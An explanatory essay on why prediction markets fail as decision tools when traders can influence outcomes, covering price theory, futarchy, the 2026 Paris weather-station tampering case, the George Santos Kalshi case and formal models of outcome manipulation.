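# Why prediction markets fail as decision tools when traders can influence the outcome

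## What a prediction market price means and how traders can affect it

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts on future events, such as whether a candidate will win an election or whether a hurricane will reach Florida. Each contract pays a fixed sum if the event happens and nothing if it does not, so its price moves with traders' estimates of the odds. Academics at the University of Iowa ran an early market on the 1988 US presidential election, and its forecast of the vote shares beat the opinion polls. The two largest platforms today are Kalshi, which US regulators licensed in 2020, and Polymarket, where traders pay in a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar. People bet play money on Manifold, a smaller site. *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities* (Macey and Enriques, 2026) reports that trading on federally registered US markets passed $25 billion in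 2025.

Some economists want to use prediction market prices to make decisions as well as forecasts. If traders can estimate the chance of a recession, perhaps they can also estimate it under each of two budgets, and a government could adopt the one with the lower chance. But some traders can cause the event they have bet on or tamper with the record that decides who gets paid, and others may move the price because they know an official is watching it.

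### Reading a price as a probability

The basic instrument in a prediction market is the event contract, which in its plain version pays $1 if and only if a stated event occurs (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2004, *Prediction Markets*). Suppose a contract on rain in Chicago this Saturday trades at 30 cents. Ana buys YES for 30 cents, and Ben takes the other side, paying 70 cents for NO. Their payments make up the dollar that one of them will collect. If it rains, Ana gains the 70 cents Ben paid. If it stays dry, Ben gains the 30 cents Ana paid.

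Whether Ana has made a good bet depends on the chance of rain. If it is 40 percent, her contract is worth 40 cents on average, so she gains 10 cents on average. If it is 20 percent, she loses 10 cents on average and should have taken Ben's side. They both break even on average only if the chance is 30 percent. Anyone with money and a different estimate therefore has a reason to trade. Buying YES pushes the price up, and buying NO pushes it down. The price settles where these pressures balance, which is why people read 30 cents as a 30 percent chance.

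In *Five Open Questions About Prediction Markets* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2006), a trader with wealth w who believes the chance of an event is e buys w(e − p)/(p(1 − p)) YES contracts at price p, where a negative number means buying NO. The formula assumes that traders weigh gains and losses in proportion to what they own. At a price of 30 cents, a trader with $1,000 buys about 476 contracts if they believe the chance is 40 percent, and about 48 if they believe it is 31 percent. When purchases of YES equal purchases of NO, the price is the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by their wealth.

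That result depends on the assumption about how people bet. *Makers or Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) describes a model by the economist Charles Manski in which every trader stakes everything on the side they prefer. In that model, the average belief behind a price p can lie anywhere from p² to 2p − p², so a 30-cent price is compatible with an average belief between 9 and 51 percent. Real traders presumably fall somewhere between the two models, so how good an approximation the price is remains an empirical question.

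Strictly speaking, a prediction market also has no single price. On May 7, 2025, a Kalshi customer could pay 32 cents for YES on US consumer prices rising more than 0.3 percent in April, or 72 cents for NO. Together these cost $1.04, and the extra 4 cents is the gap between what buyers offered for YES (28 cents) and what sellers asked (32 cents). Only $33.60 worth of contracts was available at 32 cents, and the next $3,336 worth was priced at 33 cents. The amount people can bet before the price moves far is the market's liquidity, which matters a great deal to anyone trying to push the price or profit from rigging the event.

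### How accurate the prices are

Bürgi and colleagues compared Kalshi's prices with outcomes from the platform's opening in 2021 to April 2025. Their data cover 46,282 contracts. Their headline figure of over 300,000 contracts is actually the number of prices, 313,972, taken at daily intervals and counting both sides of each trade. Events with higher prices happened more often, roughly in line with the price, and the average error shrank as a market neared its close.

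Prices are less accurate at the extremes, where contracts on unlikely events cost too much, a pattern economists call the favorite–longshot bias. Buyers of contracts priced under 10 cents lost more than 60 percent of their money, while buyers of those priced above 50 cents made a small profit. Even a small error in probability can cause a large loss. If a 5-cent contract wins 3 percent of the time, its price is off by only two percentage points, but buyers lose 40 percent of their stake on average. Heavy trading did not eliminate the bias, which appeared in the most traded fifth of contracts as well as the least traded.

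The evidence from Polymarket is less clear. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) analyzed 588 million trades and found that purchases below 10 cents lost 19.3 cents per dollar, though the estimate was too uncertain to rule out zero. When the paper pooled related contracts, such as those on all the candidates in one election, and gave each event equal weight, the same purchases gained 4.1 cents per dollar. In sports, the bias did not appear. Its size is therefore uncertain, but a price of 3 cents is still weak evidence that the chance is 3 percent rather than 1 percent, which matters when the event is a rare disaster.

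Elsewhere on the scale the prices do well against other forecasters. On the day before companies announced their earnings, prediction market prices indicated the right result 78 percent of the time and Wall Street analysts 62 percent, as one of the researchers behind that comparison reports in City AM's *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*

### Knowledge, money and power over the event

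Traders can affect a price because they know something about the event, have money to spend on moving the price, or can change the event. More than one of these often applies to the same trader, but they affect the forecast in very different ways.

A prediction market exists to collect knowledge. If Ana has a better weather model than everyone else and it puts the chance of rain at 60 percent, she buys YES at 30 cents, the price rises, and anyone who looks at the price gets a better forecast. Macey and Enriques draw on a study of Polymarket by Roberto Gómez-Cram and colleagues that traces most of the accuracy to about 3 percent of accounts, whose owners mainly analyze public information faster or better than others. The crowd supplies some 70 percent of the trading volume but almost none of the information, and its losses pay the skilled minority. Macey and Enriques conclude that trading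 on superior information usually improves the forecast, which is the only thing a prediction market produces. This is also true of much insider trading, meaning trading on information that is not public, although such trading is unlawful where it breaches a duty of confidence.

Well-informed traders can profit only if others lose to them, and people won't accept losses indefinitely. In the model that Wolfers and Zitzewitz use, the dealers who stand ready to buy and sell protect themselves against insiders by widening the gap between their buying and selling prices. That drives off ordinary traders, and with enough insiders, trading stops entirely.

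Price manipulation means trading to move the price without changing the event, and it is less powerful than it looks. If the true chance of rain is 30 percent, a trader who buys YES contracts until the price reaches 60 cents loses an average of 30 cents on each contract bought at that price, and the seller gains the same amount on average. According to Macey and Enriques, most attempts to manipulate political betting markets moved prices briefly before other traders corrected them, and in laboratory markets informed traders often earned more when a manipulator took part. This correction depends on other traders noticing the wrong price. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Crowds Believe in You*, cite an experiment on Manifold in which randomly placed trades shifted prices for weeks, more so in markets with few participants.

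A manipulator may also be willing to lose the bet. Wolfers and Zitzewitz add a term to their model for the benefit a trader gets from moving the price, which equals the amount each purchase moves the price multiplied by what that movement is worth to the trader outside the market. Suppose a one-cent rise is worth $100 to a political campaign, and each contract it buys raises the price by a thousandth of a cent. Each purchase then brings the campaign 10 cents of outside benefit, so it will trade as if a 30 percent chance were 40 percent. The outside benefit is close to zero in a market that nobody consults, but it grows once an official promises to act on the price. Using a market to make decisions therefore gives people a new motive to distort its price.

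Power over the event works differently again. No one can buy rain, but the organizer of a parade can make it start late. Suppose YES on a late start trades at 30 cents and the organizer manages to buy 10,000 contracts near that price, for $3,000. A late start now pays $10,000. If delaying the parade costs the organizer less than the $7,000 profit in money, trouble and reputation, the bet has created a reason to delay it. This is outcome manipulation: changing the event in order to win a bet. It includes changing the settlement source, which is the record, instrument or person whose report decides which contracts pay. The parade can start on time if the official clock is wrong. (Lawyers divide up manipulation by method, according to whether it works through trades, lies or deeds.)

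The organizer's purchase changes what the price estimates. Before it, 30 cents was an estimate of how often traffic and weather delay parades. Afterwards, the price of 95 cents is an estimate of what the organizer has decided to do. The parade starts late, so the forecast is right, but it is of no use to a spectator who wanted to know about the traffic. A commenter on Lsusr's blog post *Prediction Markets are for Outcomes Beyond Our Control* jokingly congratulated the market on moving from doubt to certainty, then said that people want a forecast to predict an event without affecting it.

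Prices on events that one person controls can be inaccurate even if nobody cheats. Chen and colleagues studied 6,150 Manifold markets in which people asked about their own futures, such as whether they would go to the gym three times that week. The answer was yes 4.4 percentage points less often than the final prices implied, compared with 0.9 points for markets on outside events. Part of this gap comes from the two groups' different mixes of prices, and it narrows to 2.2 points between markets at the same price. Other traders had no way to find out what the person in control knew, and the person who asked the question supplied 38 percent of the price's eventual movement toward the correct answer. On outside events, the person who opened the market supplied 9 percent.

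### Conditional markets and futarchy

Using a market to choose between options requires a price for each one. A conditional market provides this by refunding all bets unless a stated condition is met. Suppose a city council is considering a tram line, and traders can buy a contract that pays $1 if the council builds it and the average commute is shorter in three years. Ana buys one for 55 cents. If the council drops the plan, she gets her 55 cents back. If it builds the tram, she collects $1 if commutes shorten, a gain of 45 cents, and loses her 55 cents if they don't.

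Because of the refund, Ana can ignore whether the council will build the tram. Her expected profit is the chance of the tram multiplied by the difference between the chance of shorter commutes given the tram and the 55 cents she paid. That profit is zero when the price equals the chance of shorter commutes given the tram, however likely the tram is. *Prediction Markets as Decision Support Systems* (Berg and Rietz, 2003) describes a contract of this kind that the Iowa Electronic Markets ran in 1996. Traders bet on each party's share of the presidential vote, conditional on which candidate the Republicans nominated.

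A decision market is a set of conditional markets, one for each option, whose prices people compare to advise on or make a choice. If the contract conditional on building the tram trades at 55 cents and the one conditional on no tram trades at 40, the advice is to build. The economist Robin Hanson set out the idea in a 1999 article and soon extended it to government under the name futarchy, as he recalls in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*. Under futarchy, elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, and a proposal would become law when betting market prices clearly indicated that it would raise that measure.

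Hanson's manifesto, *Futarchy*, starts from the complaint that governments keep adopting policies that well-informed people knew were bad. Hanson argues that speculators who know little lose money and leave, so market prices reflect the views of relevant experts without anyone having to identify them. His evidence includes racetrack odds that improve on experts' picks and orange juice futures that improve on government weather forecasts. This is good evidence about forecasting, but the orange juice example does not test a market whose traders can influence the outcome or whose price guides a decision, since traders cannot cause a frost and no one chooses the weather based on futures prices.

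Even if traders are honest and control nothing, a conditional price may not reflect the probability the council needs. The conditional probability P(A|B) is the chance of A given that B is observed, while the causal probability P(A|do(B)) is the chance of A if someone brings B about. The two can differ widely. For example, people with high vitamin D levels are little more than half as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they also tend to be richer and thinner and to smoke less. Randomized trials suggest that taking vitamin D lowers the risk of death slightly if at all.

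Suppose half of a population is robust, with a 1 percent chance of dying this year, and half is frail, with a 3 percent chance. Suppose also that vitamin D has no effect on the risk of death, but 80 percent of people with high levels are robust, compared with 20 percent of people with low levels. Then 1.4 percent of the high group and 2.6 percent of the low group will die. A conditional market that priced death at 1.4 cents for the high group and 2.6 cents for the low group would be correct. But people who took the supplement because of those prices would gain nothing, and giving it to everyone would leave the death rate at 2 percent.

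The tram market can be distorted in the same way. Perhaps the council will build the tram only if the city's finances are healthy, and healthy finances also pay for road repairs that shorten commutes. Then the gap between 55 and 40 may reflect the finances and have little to do with the tram. Hanson's *Decision Selection Bias* is named after this kind of distortion, in which the choice itself reveals or reflects hidden information. Hanson thinks good design can mostly remove it.

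Traders may also manipulate the measure that determines a contract's payout. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people are rewarded for moving it. Wolfers and Zitzewitz give the example of traders who manipulated the prices used to settle stock-index and municipal bond futures. They warn that basing payouts on a good proxy for a policy's success can make the proxy less reliable in the same way.

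A council with 55 cents on one side and 40 on the other would therefore want to know whether any trader can lengthen commutes or falsify the survey that measures them, whether the tram's builder holds a large position, and whether the council's own reasons for building would have shortened commutes anyway. These facts determine when a price can guide a choice, and the council can't learn them from the prices.

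## Earthquakes and a tampered thermometer in Paris

In the first half of 2026, Polymarket customers could bet on whether an earthquake of magnitude 8.0 or greater would strike anywhere on Earth by June 30. The bets were to be settled using the US Geological Survey's earthquake catalog, according to a copy of the rules on the data site Struct. If a large quake struck shortly before the deadline and the agency had not yet listed it, the market could stay open for another seven days. Struct counted 253 traders and $67,000 of trading.

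An earthquake that large is an exogenous event, one that no trader can make more or less likely. Ana can profit from it only by knowing more than other traders. Suppose she knows that quakes of magnitude 8 or above have struck about once a year over the past century. If they arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in six months is 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39 percent, so she has a reason to buy YES at 25 cents.

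The price can still be badly wrong. Solflare's *Will there be an at least 8.0 magnitude earthquake in California* shows a Kalshi contract on such a quake trading at 17 percent. In 2015 the Geological Survey put the chance of one at about 7 percent over thirty years, which implies well under 1 percent for the few years the contract covers. The most likely explanation is that hardly anyone was trading. The contract is also carelessly worded. Its title sets a deadline at the start of 2028, but its rule counts quakes until almost the end of that year, so a quake in the summer of 2028 would cause a dispute.

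Industry can, however, cause smaller earthquakes. Companies that pump wastewater from oil and gas wells deep underground have set off earthquakes in Oklahoma, the largest of them a magnitude 5.8 in 2016. A magnitude 8 quake releases about 2,000 times as much energy as that. But if an exchange listed a contract on a magnitude 3 quake in one Oklahoma county before Friday, a well operator could bet on the quake and try to cause it by pumping. Kalshi's *EARTHQUAKEAREA*, the exchange's general terms for earthquake contracts, leaves the magnitude and area blank for each new listing, so the same terms could produce a contract that nobody can influence or one that a drilling company can.

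Even for a great earthquake, traders are betting on an entry in a catalog. Early magnitude estimates often shift by a tenth or two as more data arrive, so a seismologist choosing between 7.9 and 8.0 may be deciding who gets paid. Kalshi bars employees of the source agencies from trading the California contract, presumably for this reason. Outsiders would find the catalog very hard to falsify, because seismologists locate a quake by comparing when its waves reach different stations, and someone jumping beside one seismometer affects only that station's record. Kalshi's general terms also list five seismological agencies, in the United States, Europe, Japan, China and Germany, along with the national agencies of the area concerned.

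### The spikes at Charles de Gaulle

Polymarket also runs markets on each day's highest temperature in large cities. Until mid-April 2026, its Paris market depended on one weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport, run by the French forecasting agency Météo-France. Traders could buy YES or NO on each whole degree. According to Struct's copy of the rule for April 16, Polymarket took the figure from the weather website Wunderground and ignored revisions made after the data were final.

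On April 15 the station reached 18.8°C in the late afternoon and then began to cool, according to data in Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). That evening the reading climbed from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes, and the humidity fell abruptly. On the evening of April 6 the temperature reading had jumped by about 4°C. Each spike set the day's high. The Independent gives the two peaks as 21°C on April 6 and 22°C on April 15, and reports that the market-implied chance of passing 18°C had been about 1 percent on both days.

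An account named xX25Xx had paid $119 for NO on 18°C on April 15. NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) puts its profit at $21,398. The stake and profit total $21,517, so the account must have held about that many contracts, at an average price of 0.55 cents. A bet at that price breaks even if it wins about once in 180 tries. The traders on the other side had paid 99.45 cents for each YES contract, risking $21,398 in total to gain $119. These prices suggest that the account bought late in the day, when the afternoon's high seemed settled. The YES buyers had good reason to think their bet was safe if only the weather could change the reading.

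Other accounts also profited. DL News' *Polymarket bettors bag big win betting on the weather* reports that Hoaqin, an account less than a month old, bet $735 on a high of 21°C on April 6 and won nearly $14,000, which implies a price of about 5 cents. It made another $2,200 by betting against 18°C. On April 15, an account called Jiuzhou turned $500 into more than $3,000 by betting on 22°C.

Press reports usually put the winnings at $34,000, roughly the sum of the two largest wins. Smaller wins bring the total closer to $40,000. Engadget's *Someone allegedly used a hairdryer to rig Polymarket weather bets* (2026) attributes the $34,000 to a single unknown user, but the wins belonged to separate accounts, and no public evidence shows that one person controlled them. Traders bet about $1.4 million on the two days' markets, more than double the usual amount for Paris temperatures that month.

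### Suspicion and proof

The best evidence of tampering comes from Météo-France. Its technicians inspected the station and analyzed the data, and the agency then filed a complaint with the airport police for interference with an automated data processing system. It cited "physical findings" on one of its instruments but has not disclosed what they were. NPR also reports an analysis by Bubblemaps, a French data firm, which found that no other station in the area recorded the April 15 spike, although a mass of warm air would have reached them too.

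Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist whose company certifies weather data for insurers, was among those who reported the readings. He told DL News that a portable heat source held near the sensor for a few minutes could raise the reading by several degrees without leaving an obvious trace. The fall in humidity fits this explanation, because heating air lowers its relative humidity. The sensor would not have been hard to reach either, since it stands on a public road, according to Engadget.

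The battery-powered hairdryer in the headlines is a guess from weather forums and cryptocurrency sites, and other forum users suggested a lighter. Infoclimat, an association of weather enthusiasts, also flagged the readings to Météo-France. Its administrator Sébastien Brana told reporters that they had initially suspected sensor drift or a maintenance problem. A fault could easily explain one bad reading, but it is a much less likely explanation for two large evening spikes nine days apart, at a single station and in the direction that paid long-shot bettors.

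The winning bets are weaker evidence of tampering than they seem. Someone holds every unlikely contract that pays out, so a search for lucky accounts after a spike will always find some. A trader could also have bought 22°C while watching the live readings rise, without touching the sensor, and the price Jiuzhou paid, up to about 17 cents, is consistent with that. The position of xX25Xx is more suspicious, though it doesn't show that the owner was at the sensor. NPR reports that the stake was 20 times the account's typical wager and that the owner deleted the account once local meteorologists had ruled out a natural cause.

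The cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation on May 4, according to *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026) by the ANJ, France's gambling regulator. The ANJ wrote on July 17 that weather sensors "may have been hacked" and reported no arrest or charge. It also complained that Polymarket did not verify its French and European users' identities. Without that check, investigators can see what an account bought but may struggle to identify its owner.

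Polymarket changed the station for bets from April 19 onward. Struct's *Will the highest temperature in Paris be 18°C on April 19?* replaces Charles de Gaulle with Le Bourget, another Paris airport, and keeps the same website as the source. The August version in Orrery's *Highest temperature in Paris on August 7?* specifies which of the website's tables counts but still relies on one station. The change therefore doesn't make tampering harder, unless Le Bourget guards its thermometer better. Engadget found no sign that Polymarket had made anyone return their winnings.

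On July 16 the ANJ ordered French internet providers to block the site, saying that it promoted illegal gambling and citing the weather bets as an example of apparent rigging. Polymarket (2026) replied that it had blocked trading from France since November 2024 and kept the site open there only as a source of information. The ANJ says people got around the trading block. In August the company announced that it had gone to court, according to 24matins' *Polymarket attaque son blocage en France et relance le bras de fer* (2026).

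The tampering could also have harmed people who had placed no bets, because pilots and air traffic controllers use the station's readings for takeoffs and landings. Hallali warned that a false reading can be dangerous. Someone who could make a few thousand dollars by tampering has little reason to consider that danger.

### Threats over a news story

Some contracts depend on a reporter's account of what happened, which traders can try to change by threatening the reporter. Insurance Journal mentions an Israeli journalist who said that Polymarket users had pressured him to change a story about missile strikes outside Jerusalem. The Online Citizen's *The last trade*, a commentary on prediction markets, describes threats to a journalist covering the same conflict. One message read "You're going to make us lose $900,000," and the senders threatened to spend more than that to "finish" him. They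 also included details about his family and their movements.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence from Paris. Insurance Journal presents the pressure as the journalist's claim, and The Online Citizen does not name him or the people who wrote to him. If the quotation is accurate, its future tense suggests that the senders thought a rewritten story could still save their money. They had no power over the missiles, but they could try to influence the man whose report helped decide the bet, just as someone in Paris could apparently tamper with the thermometer without changing the weather.

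### How the settlement source enters the price

If an event happens with probability q and is always reported when it does, and someone produces a false report with probability t when it doesn't, a YES contract is worth q + (1 − q)t. For a magnitude 8 earthquake, t is close to zero, so the price can be read as the chance of a quake. A contract is exogenous only if traders can't influence its settlement source, so a weather contract that depends on an unguarded sensor isn't exogenous, even though traders can't change the weather in Paris.

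The effect is largest for unlikely events. Suppose that on a cool evening the true chance of a late rise above 18°C is 0.1 percent and the chance that someone heats the sensor is 0.5 percent. The contract is then worth about 0.6 cents, mostly because of the possible tampering. If the true chance were 50 percent, the same risk of tampering would add only a quarter of a cent. A very low price may therefore reflect the chance of fraud more than the chance of a freak event.

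A tamperer also needs the least money when the event is unlikely. At half a cent a contract, $119 was enough to make a profit of $21,398. At 50 cents, the same profit would have required a stake of $21,398, and an order that large in a thin market would have pushed up the price and perhaps attracted attention.

### More sensors, more sources and averages

Polymarket could settle the Paris contract from several stations. Suppose three stations all have a true high of 18°C, and someone heats one of them to 22°C. The mean rises to 19.3°C, which rounds to 19°C, so the tampering still changes the result, and the tamperer now has three sensors to choose from instead of one. The median, the middle of the three readings, stays at 18°C. It offers less protection when the true highs differ. If they are 18°C, 18°C and 19°C, heating one of the cooler stations to 22°C raises the median to 19°C. Tampering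 with one station can only move the median within the range of the true highs, so it can't produce a result of 22°C.

Using several stations is a drawback for people who need the temperature at a particular place. Hallali's company certifies readings for insurance clients at Charles de Gaulle, whose policies pay out automatically when a measured condition is met. If the policies used a median of stations around Paris, a client could go unpaid after a real extreme at the airport. These policies have the same weakness as the Polymarket contract, but somebody is paid to watch the data. Paying for monitoring may be the cheapest remedy, but it works only if whoever settles the contract waits for the monitor's verdict.

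Averaging over time addresses a different weakness, which is that a few minutes of heat can change a daily high. If someone kept the sensor 5°C too warm for half an hour, the 24-hour average would rise by only 0.1°C. To raise it by a full degree, they would have to stand beside the runway with a heater for almost five hours. A bettor might still win by tampering on a day when the true average lay near a rounding boundary, but they could not pick that day in advance with much confidence. The drawback is that many people need a forecast of the high rather than the average, such as a power company worried about air conditioning use in the hottest part of the afternoon.

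Adding sources helps only if they are independent. Polymarket read the Paris temperature through Wunderground, but the figure came from the Météo-France station, and ten websites repeating it would have repeated the same error. The rule for combining sources matters as much as their number. Suppose each of three sources has a separate 1 percent chance of being corrupted in favor of YES. If any one report is enough for YES to win, the chance of a false win is about 3 percent, compared with 1 percent for a single source. If two must agree, it is about 0.03 percent. Requiring all three makes a false YES rarer still, but then a trader holding NO needs to corrupt or silence only one.

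Honest sources also disagree. One seismological agency may put an earthquake at magnitude 7.9 and another at 8.0, and somebody has to decide between them. Accrue's *How many 7.0 or above earthquakes in 2026?* shows how Polymarket's contract on that question ranks its sources to avoid this. The US Geological Survey comes first, and another credible source counts only if a quake is still missing from the Survey's list on January 7, 2027. Ranking prevents most disputes, but the outcome then depends on the first source.

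An exchange can instead keep the power to replace a source that becomes unreliable. In a filing with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US regulator of event contracts, Kalshi reserves the right to name a new source after trading has begun. It could then drop a compromised thermometer before paying anyone, but its staff's choice of source would determine who wins. Accepting later corrections has a similar problem, since it gives the weather agency's staff a second chance to affect the payout. It would also have been slow in Paris, where the April 6 spike became a public scandal only after the one on April 15. Traders in a daily market would have had to wait weeks for their money.

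For contracts that depend on the news, an exchange could require reports from several organizations so that threatening one journalist would achieve nothing. But early accounts of a missile strike often come from one reporter on the scene, and other outlets repeat them. Requiring independent confirmation would protect that reporter, though it would delay the payout, and sometimes no second witness would appear.

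## A blog post and an earnings call: when one person decides the outcome

Whoever tampered with the thermometer in Paris had to reach the sensor and risk arrest. Other contracts are easier to rig because they depend on a decision that one person can make either way. The blogger Lsusr gives the example of a market on whether Lsusr will publish a blog post tomorrow.

Suppose Lsusr is equally happy to publish a post or not. If YES costs less than $1, Lsusr can buy it and publish a post. If YES costs more than nothing, Lsusr can buy NO and publish nothing. The profit is certain in both cases, so nobody else can safely trade at any price between zero and $1. Trading is unsafe even if Lsusr doesn't know the market exists, because a trader could buy YES at 99 cents and pay Lsusr a small fee to write something.

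Most people do care about the outcome, so Lsusr next imagines being willing to change it for $500. Lsusr claims that the market then works as a forecast if its liquidity is below $500 and fails completely if it is above. This is surprising, because more liquidity usually makes a price more trustworthy by letting well-informed traders win more money. But "liquidity of $500" could mean several things, so a precise version of the claim needs a formula for how much someone can earn by buying YES and then making the event happen.

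### What it pays to cause an event

In many small markets, traders deal with an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and trades with anyone. The best-known version comes from Hanson's *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (2007). It builds on scoring rules, formulas that pay a forecaster according to the probability they gave to the actual outcome. The logarithmic rule pays b ln(r) plus a constant, where r is that probability, ln is the natural logarithm and b sets the size of the stakes. In Hanson's market version, anyone can replace the current forecast with their own. They collect the payment for their forecast and owe the payment for the one they replaced.

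If a trader buys YES, raising its price from p to p′, and the event happens, their profit is b ln(p′) − b ln(p) = b ln(p′/p). If the event doesn't happen, they lose the b ln((1 − p)/(1 − p′)) they paid for their contracts. Since the price can't go above $1, nobody can earn more than b ln(1/p) by buying YES and causing the event.

Lsusr therefore has a reason to buy YES and write the post if b ln(1/p) is greater than $500. At a starting price of 50 cents, ln(1/p) is 0.693, so b must be above about 721. At 1 cent, ln(1/p) is 4.605, so b only has to be above about 109.

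| Starting price of YES | Maximum profit if b = 100 | Value of b at which the maximum profit is $500 | Stake needed at that b to push the price to 99 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 cents | $11 | 4,746 | $10,927 |
| 50 cents | $69 | 721 | $2,822 |
| 10 cents | $230 | 217 | $977 |
| 1 cent | $461 | 109 | $499 |

Unlikely outcomes pay the most to bring about and, as in Paris, require the smallest stake.

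The maximum profit is also the most that the market's sponsor can lose if the event happens, because the sponsor covers whatever the traders win. A sponsor who raises b to attract better forecasters also raises the reward for rigging the event. In these terms, Lsusr's claim is that the forecast fails when the sponsor's maximum loss on an outcome exceeds the cost of causing it. On an exchange like Kalshi, where other people supply the contracts, the equivalent of b ln(1/p) is the gap between $1 and the asking price, added up over every YES contract on offer.

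A market below the threshold can still change the outcome. Suppose b is 60 and the price is 1 cent. Lsusr fully expects to write a post and buys YES up to 99 cents, paying $276 for 551 contracts. The profit can't cover the $500 worth of effort that writing takes, so nobody would plan to rig this market. By the next evening Lsusr has lost interest in writing, and the price has collapsed because no post has appeared. Lsusr can now recover the $276 only by publishing, which pays $551, more than the effort is worth.

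The same comparison applies when no one person decides the outcome but money can change it. Some contracts pay out according to the price of a cryptocurrency at a set minute, and a trader can push that price by buying or selling the currency. Macey and Enriques cite research on such contracts that found bursts of trading in the currency just before settlement, followed by large reversals. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) shows that this manipulation takes money from ordinary traders in the prediction market and makes the currency's price less informative.

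### What happens when other traders notice

Several commenters on Lsusr's post thought that other traders would defeat the plan. Suppose b is 110 and the price is 1 cent. Lsusr could then earn up to $507, just over the $500 it takes to get Lsusr to write. Lsusr pays $75 for 505 contracts, which raises the price to 50 cents. Other traders then guess the plan and buy until the price reaches 99 cents. Writing would now earn Lsusr only $430, so Lsusr no longer has enough reason to do it.

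But Lsusr can also sell. At these prices the market maker will buy back the 505 contracts for $430, so Lsusr can make a $355 profit without writing the post. The traders who pushed the price up then lose everything they paid. If they foresee this, they won't bid the price up, and a low price gives Lsusr a reason to buy and publish. No forecast is stable, because Lsusr profits by doing the opposite of what the price implies.

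Selling is less attractive in a more liquid market. If b is 1,000, buying until the price reaches 50 cents gives Lsusr 4,595 contracts for $683. Selling them after the price reaches 99 cents brings in $3,912, because each sale lowers the price of the next. Keeping them and publishing brings in $4,595. The extra $683 more than pays for the effort, so Lsusr publishes. In this example, selling is better when b is below about 732. So the commenters' objection is right about markets of moderate size, but Lsusr's conclusion holds for large ones.

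In February 2026, the former congressman George Santos traded on Kalshi on whether he would attend the State of the Union address. While he held YES, he posted on X about what he should wear to the speech, and the price rose within hours, according to The Block's *Former Rep. George Santos agrees to pay $35,000 in CFTC settlement*. His statements could move the price because traders knew that he controlled the outcome. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) found that he had made misleading statements to move the price in favor of his positions. He gave up a profit of about $17,570 and paid a penalty of almost the same size, without admitting or denying the findings. Akin Gump's *CFTC Targets George Santos for Manipulative Trading in State of the Union* (2026) describes the case as the agency's first action for market manipulation in a prediction market. Kalshi later banned Santos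 for life and imposed its own penalty of $71,356, according to the Washington Examiner's *Kalshi bans George Santos for life over State of the Union*.

If Lsusr buys YES and publishes, the final price of 99 cents is accurate. One commenter saw this as a strength of markets. But like the price after the parade organizer's purchase, it includes the effect of the bet, and a market cannot show what would have happened if Lsusr had been unable to trade.

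Another commenter pointed out that a reader who wants a post could pay for it by buying NO. This makes YES cheaper, and Lsusr can collect the reader's money by buying YES and writing the post. Lsusr calls a market with more than $500 of liquidity "a regular market," meaning one in which people are buying and selling the post itself.

### When several traders can change the outcome

Companies have run internal prediction markets on questions such as whether a project will finish on time, and the employees who trade often work on the project. In *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2007) built what they believed was the first formal model of traders who can influence the outcome. In their model, optimists buy YES and then have a reason to help the project, while pessimists buy NO and have a reason to hinder it. Their efforts partly cancel out, so both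 sides waste some of their work.

The efforts rarely cancel out exactly. In the version with two equally cautious traders, the net effect makes events priced below 50 cents more likely and events priced above it less likely, because a given effort changes the probability most when the probability is near 50 percent. If the project will probably fail, the optimist's estimate is closer to 50 percent than the pessimist's, so the optimist expects the same effort to achieve more and works harder. The market therefore makes the outcome harder to predict, though the net effect never moves the price past 50 cents. This fits a comment on Lsusr's post that people are encouraged to make unlikely things happen when influence is easy. Ottaviani and Sørensen did not measure the effect in a real company.

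In *Trading On A Rigged Game*, Chakraborty and Das ask when a price still carries information if the traders also decide the outcome. Their model has two players, Alice and Bob, and two stages. Each player starts with a private piece of evidence that points to YES or NO. In the first stage, Alice trades with an automated market maker that starts at 50 cents, and then Bob may trade. In the second stage, both vote YES or NO, and the contract pays the share of YES votes, so it is worth nothing, 50 cents or $1. The vote stands for whatever each player does to affect the outcome, such as finishing their part of a product on time. Bob has a known chance of not trading, in which case he votes according to his evidence.

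If Alice raises the price, she will vote YES whatever her evidence, because her contracts pay more if she does. Bob can see the price, so he knows her vote and can choose whether the contract pays $1 or 50 cents. Suppose Hanson's logarithmic rule sets the prices, with liquidity parameter b, and Alice has moved the price to 70 cents. If Bob buys YES and votes YES, the contract pays $1 and he earns 0.357b. If he votes NO, the contract pays 50 cents, and he earns only 0.087b by selling until the price falls to 50 cents. He therefore votes YES. If Alice had raised the price to 90 cents, voting YES would earn him 0.105b and voting NO would earn him 0.511b, so he would vote NO. At 80 cents, either vote would earn him the same amount.

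This produces two kinds of equilibrium, meaning that neither player could do better by changing plans. If Bob is likely to trade, Alice moves the price to 80 cents, the highest price at which he will still cooperate. Bob then pushes it to $1, and both vote YES. (They can do the same with NO, with Alice moving the price to 20 cents and Bob pushing it to zero.) Alice takes about 68 percent of the profit and Bob 32 percent. Together they earn b ln 2, the maximum the formula above allows at a starting price of 50 cents. Bob ignores his evidence when he trades and votes.

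If Bob is unlikely to trade, Alice has to guess how he will vote and trade on that guess. Suppose there is a 99 percent chance that he doesn't trade, and she thinks there is a 75 percent chance that he votes YES. She votes YES and moves the price to about 87 cents, the average payout she expects. Her price now contains information, and under a mild assumption an observer can work out her private evidence from it.

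The chance that Bob trades determines which equilibrium occurs. With the logarithmic rule, Alice's price is informative only if that chance is below about 17 percent when she is nearly 50-50 about his evidence, and below about 4 percent when she is 82 percent sure of it. In the most favorable case, the limit on Bob's chance of trading is 20 percent. In both equilibria, Bob's trade moves the price to exactly what the contract will pay, so the market would seem to work perfectly to an observer who judged it only by its final price.

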